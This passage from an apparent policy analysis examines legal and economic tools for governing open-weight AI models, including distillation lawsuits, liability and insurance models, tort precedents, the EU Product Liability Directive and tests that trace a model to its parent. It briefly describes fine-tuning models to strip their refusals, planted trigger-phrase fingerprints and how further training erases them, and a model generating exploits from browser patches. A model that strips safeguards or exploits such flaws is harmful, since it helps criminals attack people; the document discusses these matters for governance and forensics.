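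Distillation is a harder case because the Act does not prohibit reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), and a provider cannot easily call an answer secret after sending it to a customer. But the Act does prohibit acquiring secrets by misrepresentation, and using a fake account fits that description well. A developer's best precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Anyone could get an insurance quote from Compulife's website, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of quotes might still misappropriate the secret database behind them. No court has yet decided whether that reasoning extends to a model's answers.

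Publication can also end trade secret protection. After programmers posted code for unlocking DVDs in 1999, the film industry's licensing body sued people who had republished it and won an injunction. A California appeals court reversed the injunction in 2004 because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. The owner of leaked weights could still sue the thief, but would have a much weaker claim against someone who downloaded them after they had spread widely.

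**Computer misuse** law punishes unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not violate the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who distils a model therefore probably has a good defence. A company that keeps opening accounts under false names after the provider has banned it is in a worse position. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which kept entering Facebook's systems after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. Such a claim covers only the access to the computers, so it does not make the resulting model illegal to possess.

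**Copyright** is probably the weakest claim against distillation. American law requires a human author, so purely machine-written answers have no copyright. Anthropic's terms also give customers any rights that do exist in the answers. The student model contains none of the teacher's weights. Copyright might cover stolen weights, but courts have not settled whether numbers produced by an automatic training process can be copyrighted.

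AI companies would also have to argue against their own past defences. Lichtenberg (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside its 2025 copyright settlement, in which it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. The judge in that case had ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A distiller could cite that ruling against Anthropic, although a court might be less favourable to someone who trained a direct competitor.

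All these claims are harder to pursue against a company in China. An American court may have jurisdiction because the requests went to American servers, but it cannot order a search of offices in Beijing, and a Chinese court may refuse to enforce its judgment. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened sanctions against overseas developers that steal from American companies, according to Quartz (2026). Sanctions could deprive Moonshot of American customers and suppliers, which is a real deterrent for a company that wants to sell abroad, but they would not remove weights it has already published.

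A developer has almost no legal claim against a rival that matches its model independently. Trade secret and copyright law both allow someone to reach the same result through their own work. A patent does cover independent development, but its owner must publish the invention and then prove that a rival used it inside a private data centre. Suing copiers can therefore delay competition only to the extent that competitors depend on copying. Anthropic believes that the three Chinese developers depend on it "in significant part". If Moonshot is right about K3, winning every lawsuit would barely have delayed that model.

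### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The copying lag is easier to measure than its causes. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single index of general ability and calculates how long open-weight models take to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also covers general ability, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Lyptus Research did the same in a study reported by The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists some newer and more specialised results.

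| Source | Published | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General, one model | 3.4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
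| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag have fallen considerably since 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues recount. The estimate of six months to a year that Zhang cites seems to come from a different Epoch AI study, about models small enough to run on consumer hardware. These models take longer to catch up than open-weight models in general, so the figure overstates the lag for anyone who can rent a large server.

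Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers define catching up. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for measurement error. Replacing this lenient rule with one that requires a strictly higher score lengthens the average lag from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule, but it probably had under the lenient one because the error ranges overlap so much.

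How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran long simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier on these simulations. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to real attacks.

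Published scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise finds closed models more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores. Developers of closed models also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, which hides part of their lead. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

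More importantly for a regulator, all these figures give the age of the closed models that open ones match today, and today's best closed model may keep its lead for a longer or shorter time. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. In June, CEPS treated an open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos within 18 months as a pessimistic scenario.

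By October, part of that scenario had already happened. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.AI's figures, which put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 at detecting software vulnerabilities, with 84.5% against 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was far behind at exploiting them, completing 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test against 247 for Mythos 5. It had therefore matched a model only about four months older if the danger lies in finding flaws, but not if it lies in exploiting them.

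A model that trails the frontier can also be dangerous. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. An order meant to keep that ability from criminals fails as soon as any available model has it, even if better models exist. The general lag behind the frontier is only a rough guide, so a regulator should measure the particular ability it wants to restrict.

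The sceptics' premise that rivals soon match closed models is nevertheless well supported. A lag of three to seven months is short compared with the years courts often take to decide a contested case.

### How much time an order gains

An order against a hosted model keeps an ability off the market from the day access ends until the day an equivalent appears. Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0, the government takes 30 days to get it withdrawn, and a rival outside the government's reach launches an equivalent on day 37. The order keeps the ability off the market for 7 days. If the rival instead takes six months and launches on day 182, the order keeps it off the market for 152 days.

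| Access ends on | Equivalent on day 37 | Equivalent on day 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 34 days gained | 179 days gained |
| Day 30 | 7 days gained | 152 days gained |
| Day 60 | Nothing gained | 122 days gained |

When a rival can match a model quickly, a withdrawal order is worth making only if it also comes quickly. If the rival needs 37 days, a government that takes 30 days to act instead of 3 loses four fifths of its possible gain. If the rival needs six months, the same delay loses only about 15%. Hearings and appeals before withdrawal may be fair to the developer but delay the order until it is no longer useful.

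K3 did come out 37 days after Fable 5, but it was not a full equivalent. CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall. Moonshot also launched K3 as a hosted service and, according to Quartz, planned to publish the full weights on 27 July, which was day 48. Until then, the Chinese government could have had K3 switched off. Commerce's order against Fable 5 took effect on day 3, and the US government had lifted it by day 21, so K3 arrived too late to undercut it. But if Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the order achieved nothing anyway.

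The lag also depends partly on how soon the order comes. Distillers need access to the teacher model, so withdrawing it quickly limits how much they can collect and may delay an equivalent model. If the order comes on day 30, they have already had a month of access, and MiniMax allegedly needed only a day to redirect its traffic to a new model. A quick order does not delay a rival that is developing the ability independently.

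The value of the gained time depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Seven days is enough for a browser company to issue an emergency fix, but not for a hospital to replace equipment that no longer receives updates. Five months would help the hospital much more if the order let defenders keep using the model, which the June order at first did not.

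## Whether liability deters a developer before release

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but a court can still make it pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to test the model first or to keep the weights private. The sceptics assume that this reason is too weak for penalties to deter enough. Economists identified most of the factors that determine its strength decades before anyone published a language model.

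### Shavell's four factors applied to open weights

In 1984, Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on four factors and concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while the law should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. An open-weight release has some features of both kinds of risk.

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability, because the developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, while a regulator usually has to ask. But once the weights are public, the danger also depends on what strangers do with them, which the developer cannot know. A government may know more about this, for example from intelligence about terrorists looking for help with a weapon. In a variant of Shavell's formal model that fits this case well, the company knows one part of the possible harm and only the regulator knows the other. If the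 company underestimates the part it doesn't know, it takes too little care.

**Ability to pay** varies widely among developers. Google could pay damages of many billions of dollars, but a university laboratory or a hobbyist who fine-tunes and republishes a model could not. A court can also take only the assets within its reach, so even a wealthy Chinese developer may be judgment-proof in America if it has little property abroad.

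A developer can more easily escape a lawsuit after an open release, because a victim may have to prove which model a criminal used. Some harms are also spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a fraudster takes $200 from each of a million people, the total is $200 million, but hiring a lawyer would cost each victim more than they lost.

Administrative cost favours liability because courts act only after harm, whereas a regulator would have to examine many releases that would never have hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A regulator that examined only the few most capable models would also avoid most of the unnecessary reviews.

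The main argument against relying on liability is therefore that some developers cannot pay damages and some are never successfully sued. Shavell's model shows how much each problem matters.

### The condition for taking care

Suppose a company spends an amount *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. An accident would cause harm *h*. The chance that the company is then held liable is *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. The company chooses *x* to minimise

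*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society would like it to minimise *x + p(x) × h*. When the choice is about a single precaution, such as one safety test, the company takes it only if

**cost < (fall in accident probability) × (chance of being held liable) × (the smaller of harm and assets).**

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a model that might cause $10 billion of harm. A $20 million safety test would cut the probability of that harm from 2% to 1%, and victims would have a 30% chance of holding the developer liable. The test would reduce expected harm by $100 million (1% × $10 billion). It would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $3 million (1% × 30% × $1 billion), because the developer cannot pay out more than its assets. The developer therefore skips the test, even though its benefit to society is five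 times its cost.

| Developer's assets | Value of the test if the chance of liability is 0.3 | Value if liability is certain |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| $1 billion | $3 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $30 million | $100 million |

In this example, better investigation alone would not lead the developer with $1 billion to run the test. Even if victims always won, that developer would value the test at $10 million, which is less than its cost. A developer with $10 billion would run the test despite a 70% chance of escaping liability. At those odds, assets of about $6.7 billion are enough to make the test worthwhile.

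When defendants often escape liability, the usual remedy is to raise damages. If the chance of liability is *q*, a court can multiply the damages by 1/*q*, so that the expected payment equals the harm. Here that means damages of about $33 billion instead of $10 billion. A company that could pay $33 billion would then value the test at the full $100 million. The developer with $1 billion would still value it at $3 million, because it cannot lose more than its $1 billion in assets, however high the damages are.

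The same weakness affects the decision whether to release the model. Without the test, the developer's expected payment is 2% × 0.3 × $1 billion, or $6 million, while the expected harm is $200 million. The developer will publish the weights if it expects to gain more than $6 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company can lose only what it owns.

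Companies have reasons besides liability to be careful, such as their reputation and the consciences of their staff. Customers also punish a company whose product hurts them. They are less likely to punish it for harm to other people, and the victims of a cyberattack usually have no connection to the model's developer.

Shavell's conclusions about combining liability and regulation follow from the same arithmetic. If companies always face suit and can always pay, liability alone is best. If *q* or *y* is very low, liability adds nothing to regulation. Between these extremes, the best policy uses both, often with a lower safety standard than regulation alone would need, because companies that pose large risks will exceed the standard to avoid damages. For an open-weight developer with $3 million, only a required test matters. The threat of a lawsuit could lead Google to take precautions that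 no regulator had thought to require.

### Developers that underestimate the danger

Whether liability leads a developer to take care also depends on how safe the developer believes its model is. A developer might be able to pay all $10 billion and be certain to face a successful lawsuit, but be convinced that its model is ten times safer than it is. It would then expect the test to cut the probability of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%, value the test at $10 million and skip it.

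Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this problem in a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer either releases its product to everyone or tests it on a limited group of users. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the product widely or withdraw it. Liability is a tax equal to the harm the product turns out to cause other people.

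If the developer and society agree about the risks, this tax leads the developer to make exactly the choices society would want, including how many people to enroll in the trial. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a smaller bill and releases products that society would hold back. A developer that sees no danger expects to owe nothing, so the tax does not affect its choices until it has to pay.

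A regulator could instead charge the developer before release, using its own estimate of the harm. But the right charge also depends on the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The best policy in the model is to require a limited trial when the risk is uncertain enough, then approve or forbid wider release based on the results.

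Guerreiro and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their first version, in November 2023. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal, even for developers with limited liability, as long as testing was cheap. The 2026 version instead finds that testing followed by approval reaches the ideal without liability. This approach also works when the tax cannot exceed the developer's sales revenue, a limit that makes after-the-fact liability fail even if everyone agrees about the risks. That limit is a particular problem for free downloads, which produce no sales revenue, although the developer may have money from other sources.

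The newer result is a serious argument for control before release, but it depends on treating the regulator's beliefs as correct. If the regulator is wrong, the same power to forbid a release would block useful models. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves think liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them only slightly.

The paper also treats irreversible release briefly. It represents such a release by giving the second period no weight, so a trial has no later decision to inform. The regulator then allows releases whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. Real developers, however, can offer a model to a limited group as a hosted service, learn from the results and publish the weights later. Everything before publication is reversible, so a trial can still be useful even though publication is permanent.

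### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes the best-known case for applying strict liability to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To win a negligence claim, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, so a developer might have taken every known precaution and still have been wrong to release it. Strict liability makes the developer weigh the risk that remains after those precautions.

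This is an especially good argument for open weights, where the decision to publish matters more than anything the developer can do afterwards. But strict liability does not always produce more care from a developer that might go bankrupt. Shavell showed in 1986 that negligence gives such a company a stronger incentive to take care, because taking proper care lets it escape liability entirely. Suppose our developer has $5 billion. Under strict liability, the $20 million test cuts its expected payment from $30 million to $15 million. That saves less than the test costs, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if courts regard the test as reasonable care, running it cuts the expected payment from $30 million to nothing, so the developer runs it. Strict liability is still better at discouraging a release that is dangerous even after testing.

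American courts already impose strict liability on some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but they generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) objects that requiring the activity to be uncommon exempts dangerous activities merely because many people engage in them. A court that kept this requirement might exempt AI developers from strict liability as releases became common, although only a few companies currently train the most advanced models.

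Weil proposes using punitive damages to address disasters that no developer could pay for, or that would leave no court to hear the case. The developer would be charged for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens. For instance, suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident through the same weakness. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages to the smaller case, since a 1% chance of paying $1 billion also costs $10 million on average. The developer would then take the larger danger into account before release.

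To set such an award, a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The award would also face constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 20 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's award would punish a developer for creating a risk to millions of such people. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting a civil fine, but the developer would still need $1 billion to pay it.

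Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung are more cautious in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a 2024 Lawfare essay. They see liability as a useful complement to safety regulation but doubt that it can be the main safeguard, partly because judges and juries lack technical expertise and the worst harms could exceed what any company can pay. Weil's reforms would partly answer this objection by making a solvent developer take small chances of disaster more seriously, but they would do little to deter a start-up with no assets to lose.

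Strict liability could also deter releases that would benefit society. Suppose a free model is worth $300 million to its users and carries $100 million of expected harm, but earns its developer only $5 million by attracting business customers. Society would gain $200 million from the release, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $95 million. Open-weight developers are especially likely to face this problem because they give most of the benefit away. For industries whose innovations benefit society more than the innovator, Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that the government set safety standards in advance and reduce or eliminate liability for companies that meet them.

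### Compulsory insurance

The most direct way to deal with developers that cannot pay damages is to require them to carry insurance, since they are unlikely to buy enough voluntarily. At a fair price, insuring the example developer against $10 billion in damages would cost 2% × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $60 million, while its expected cost without insurance is $6 million. Nine tenths of the premium would cover damages that the developer could otherwise avoid paying through bankruptcy.

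If the law requires the developer to buy insurance anyway, the effect depends on whether the insurer can tell if the developer ran the safety test. If so, it can charge $60 million without the test and $30 million with it. The $20 million test then saves $30 million in premiums, so the developer runs it. If the insurer cannot tell, it must charge the same premium either way, and the developer has even less reason to test than it had without insurance, because its own $1 billion is no longer at stake. Shavell warned in 1986 that requiring insurance could backfire in this way.

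*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a long dispute over how well insurers regulate their customers in other industries. Some have audited customers, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. AI insurers would probably fall between these cases, because they could easily confirm that a test took place but would find it much harder to judge whether the test was any good or whether safeguards would survive fine-tuning.

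Trout thinks insurance could make the leading AI companies safer, but only with a carefully designed mandate. The mandate would cover catastrophes but not routine claims, and would encourage the major developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A developer could not satisfy it by setting up its own insurance company, because the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also describes cases in which insurance made things worse.

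Insurance can also counter the optimism described earlier, because the insurer sets the premium by its own estimate of the danger, and even a confident developer has to pay it. But big insurers are currently reluctant to make that estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues note that several have tried to exclude AI liabilities from their corporate policies.

An insurer covering open weights would have to set its price before publication. With a hosted model, the insurer can require the operator to fix a flaw or switch the model off, and it can cancel the policy if the operator refuses. It has no such power over published copies, which could cause harm for years. A sensible insurer would therefore charge much more to cover open weights, and the developer would face that price while it could still decide not to publish.

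The total might be more than private insurers could cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) cites the precedent of nuclear power, where governments sometimes cover losses above the private limit, but questions whether taxpayers should underwrite the risks of a private technology. A $3 million start-up could not afford a $60 million premium, so the insurance requirement would in effect ban its release. That makes the requirement an ex ante rule, which a developer abroad could ignore as easily as any other.

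Shavell's other remedies have similar limits. A minimum-assets rule would exclude developers that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Making a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes works only if the developer has a rich parent company. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, though prosecutors would usually have to prove more than an honest misjudgment.

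### Other people's crimes and modifications

All these calculations assume that a developer would be liable for what others do with its model, but an American court might well disagree. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it could have foreseen this kind of harm, and that no later act (an "intervening" or "superseding" cause) broke the legal connection between the release and the injury. Each requirement lowers the chance of liability in Shavell's condition.

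In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court reasoned that the makers were too far removed from the criminals and that the number of possible victims was very large. A developer who publishes model weights for anonymous strangers could make much the same argument.

Two cases about fertiliser may be the closest precedents on foreseeability and intervening crimes. Terrorists used fertiliser to make the bombs that struck the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. Victims of the Oklahoma City attack and the owner of the World Trade Center sued manufacturers, arguing that they should have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims because the manufacturers had sold a useful product that criminals deliberately turned into bombs.

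A developer's position could be worse than a fertiliser maker's. Under a widely accepted rule, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in New York used similar reasoning to let victims' claims proceed against the airlines and against Boeing, whose cockpit doors the victims said were inadequate. A developer whose own tests show that its model can write working attacks on hospital networks will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

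Liability also gives a developer a reason not to test a model before release, since a bad result would be strong evidence in a future victim's lawsuit. A court may find that failing to test was negligent, but a developer could still prefer defending against that claim to explaining a bad result. A law that requires testing takes that decision away from the developer.

The law on modified products is even less favourable to victims in some states. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for defective design after someone else had destroyed a key safety feature, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals looks very similar. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder without its guard,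 the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of such a change. A warning would not help much with AI models, because the person who removes a model's safeguards usually wants them gone. Many other states hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable modifications, so the result could depend on where the victim sues.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) finds that if users can pay for the harm they do, making them alone liable is more efficient than making the manufacturer pay. If users have too little money, it can be best for the manufacturer to cover the shortfall. People who misuse models are often poor or impossible to find, which favours making the developer pay. But a manufacturer that sells its product can add the expected cost of liability to the price, which discourages some buyers. Developers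 who release models for free can't discourage users this way.

Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability between developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, depending on where the harm originates. They also want liability to ensure that companies know how to retrain a system after a breach. Retraining works well mainly for hosted models.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

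The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for some harms caused by defective products, expressly including software, so claimants don't have to prove carelessness. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover models published before then. The EU also planned a separate directive to make other AI claims easier to prove but, as Tran notes, never adopted it.

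The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model for anyone to use, change and share is exempt. Software is commercial if the supplier provides it in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security or compatibility. Free supply can also be commercial. If a large company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, a victim could reasonably argue that the release was part of its business. A licence that forbids certain uses may also disqualify a model from counting as free and open-source. Courts have not yet decided either point, or whether a bare file of weights counts as software.

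The exemption does not cover other products that include the software. If a company builds an exempt model into a medical device and sells the device, a patient injured by a defect in the model can sue the company but not the volunteer who published the model. The company therefore has good reason to test the model before using it. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market can also be liable as its manufacturer.

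The directive is more generous to victims than the American cases when a third party contributes to the harm. If a defect and someone else's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim, even if the other person committed a crime by hacking the product. But the victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a model that follows a criminal's instructions may not be defective. The directive also compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. After an attack on a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its network.

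## Tracing a harm to a copy, a modifier or a user

Even if a court excuses a developer because a criminal's act came between the release and the injury, the state can still prosecute the criminal. The sceptics' fourth premise is that investigators cannot find that person when the model runs on a private computer. The developer does see nothing in that case, but criminals leave evidence in many places besides a developer's logs.

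### The evidence at each link of the chain

Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to write to 20,000 pensioners, posing as each one's bank. The model runs on the fraudster's own computer. It is a version of an open-weight model that an anonymous hobbyist trained to stop refusing requests and uploaded to a repository. The table compares the evidence in this case with the evidence there would be if the fraudster had used a hosted model.

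| Who might hold evidence | Hosted model | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Saved drafts and messages, and the provider's logs of the account, payments, internet address and prompts | The model, prompts and drafts on the fraudster's own computer |
| Hobbyist | The provider's record of the customer and the training examples, if the hobbyist altered the model through the provider | An upload account, a description page and the altered weights |
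| Repository | Usually nothing | Records of uploads and downloads |
| Original developer | The same logs, if it hosts the model itself | Training and test records, but nothing about the fraud |

Investigators can trace a harm more easily when the model is hosted. The provider can search its logs for the text of a message, find the account that requested it and hand over the payment details under a warrant. But the account may be in a false name, as in the alleged distillation of Claude, and many providers delete logs after a set period to protect customers' privacy.

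When a fraudster runs a local copy, investigators usually have to start from the crime instead of the model. They can try to trace the phone numbers or email accounts used to send the messages, the bank account that received the victims' money, and whoever withdrew it. If this leads to an arrest, the fraudster's computer may hold better evidence than a provider's logs, since the model, the prompts and the list of victims could all be on it, though encryption may keep the police out. The repository's download records can help confirm that a suspect fetched the altered model, but they are a poor way to identify a suspect among everyone who downloaded it.

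Open weights also make it harder to recognise AI-generated material. Tse and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model can attach a hidden mark to everything the model produces. People who run the weights themselves can leave the mark out.

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes that each party answer for the decisions it controlled. The developer controls training, testing and release, while the repository controls what it displays about a model's origin and which checks it runs on files. People who build products control what the model can reach and what the product records, and users answer for deliberate misuse. The evidence is split among these parties in roughly the same way, because people mostly keep records of their own decisions.

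The hobbyist who removed the model's refusals is the hardest person in this chain to reach. Removing them made the fraud easier, but the hobbyist never contacted the victims or handled their money. Investigators who catch the fraudster may still have only a username for the hobbyist.

### Tracing a model to its parent

Technical tests can at least show which model the hobbyist altered. This matters to a developer enforcing a licence, and to a regulator deciding whose safeguards failed.

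Some methods require the developer to prepare before release. A developer can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model. A watermark is a more general hidden pattern in the model's weights or behaviour. *DNF* (2026) describes a fingerprint that worked every time in the untouched model and 62% to 91% of the time after further training on ordinary data. Only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered it. *KinGuard* (2026) found that further training completely erased one older fingerprint, and that merging the model with another quickly erased two. Each paper proposes its own fingerprint, so independent tests might show weaker results. A planted fingerprint also can't help trace models already in circulation, and a developer that reveals the secret phrase in court shows everyone else what to remove.

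If investigators have both sets of weights, they can compare them directly without any preparation. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have different starting points, while a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take two models and measure how closely their internal units line up.
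2. Shuffle the units of one model, which leaves its answers unchanged, and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Compare the original match with the shuffled ones. For unrelated models, the original order should do no better than a random one.

If the original order beats 999 random ones, the probability of such a match between unrelated models is 1 in 1,000. A faster calculation gives much smaller probabilities without shuffling. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been further trained on 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2. A second test works better on deliberately disguised models but does not give exact probabilities.

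Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a simpler measurement to detect looser relationships. They square all the weights in a block, add them up and take the square root. They repeat this for every layer to get a profile of the model, then calculate how strongly two profiles correlate. On more than 110 pairs, the method distinguished between unrelated models, models in the same series and models that shared a parent. Older methods recognised a shared parent but often confused the other two groups. For the hobbyist's model, an investigator needs to establish a shared parent.

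A company may instead offer a suspect model only as a hosted service, so that outsiders can query it but cannot see its weights. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test for copying in this case by checking whether the suspect shares the original model's mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they choose 40 that the original answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. They then count how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers.

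Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged as related, it detected 87.8% of related pairs, while four older methods detected between 7% and 19%. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) had reported that one of those four found 80% to 90% of related models, with 90% to 95% of its accusations correct. Much of the difference came from prompt format. When Zhang and colleagues used the same plain format for every model, the best older method detected 81.6% of related pairs and their own detected 89.8%.

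A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for accusing people based on this test alone. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from its own. The test would find about 88 of them but would also flag 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models, so more than half of the accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on the test alone for enforcement, and they did not try it against people seeking to evade it. A sensible investigator would use a match as grounds to ask a court for access to the weights.

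The order of a model's training data can also provide evidence that another model was derived from it. Models remember examples from late in training slightly better than early ones, and fine-tuned versions keep traces of this pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for the pattern in more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six, the probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. But the test requires the order of the original training data, which developers may refuse to disclose for fear of copyright claims.

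Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its writing alone. One method searches the writing for phrases that also occur in the training data, and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. The fraudster's 20,000 messages might contain that much text, but the message one pensioner received would not. Another method repeats the end of the original training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained copies. With 640 tokens from a medium-sized model, the median probability of a chance result was about 1 in 700. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the method weakens if someone has substantially fine-tuned the model.

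A model can have more than one parent because people merge models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises tests that identify only one ancestor, and proposes returning every likely ancestor. Researchers also disagree about whether a distilled model is related to the original. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent because it started from its own random starting weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues count it as related. A court would have to decide which kind of relationship matters legally before asking an expert whether two models are related.

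These methods are now good at linking a model to its parent, particularly when investigators have the weights, but they don't identify the person who altered the model or typed the prompt. If police proved that the fraudster's messages came from a descendant of Llama, anyone who had downloaded such a model would still be a possible suspect.

### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

Even after investigators identify the person who altered a model, the law must make that person responsible for something. The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to someone else's repository, and a person who modifies the model becomes a new provider only if the change is significant.

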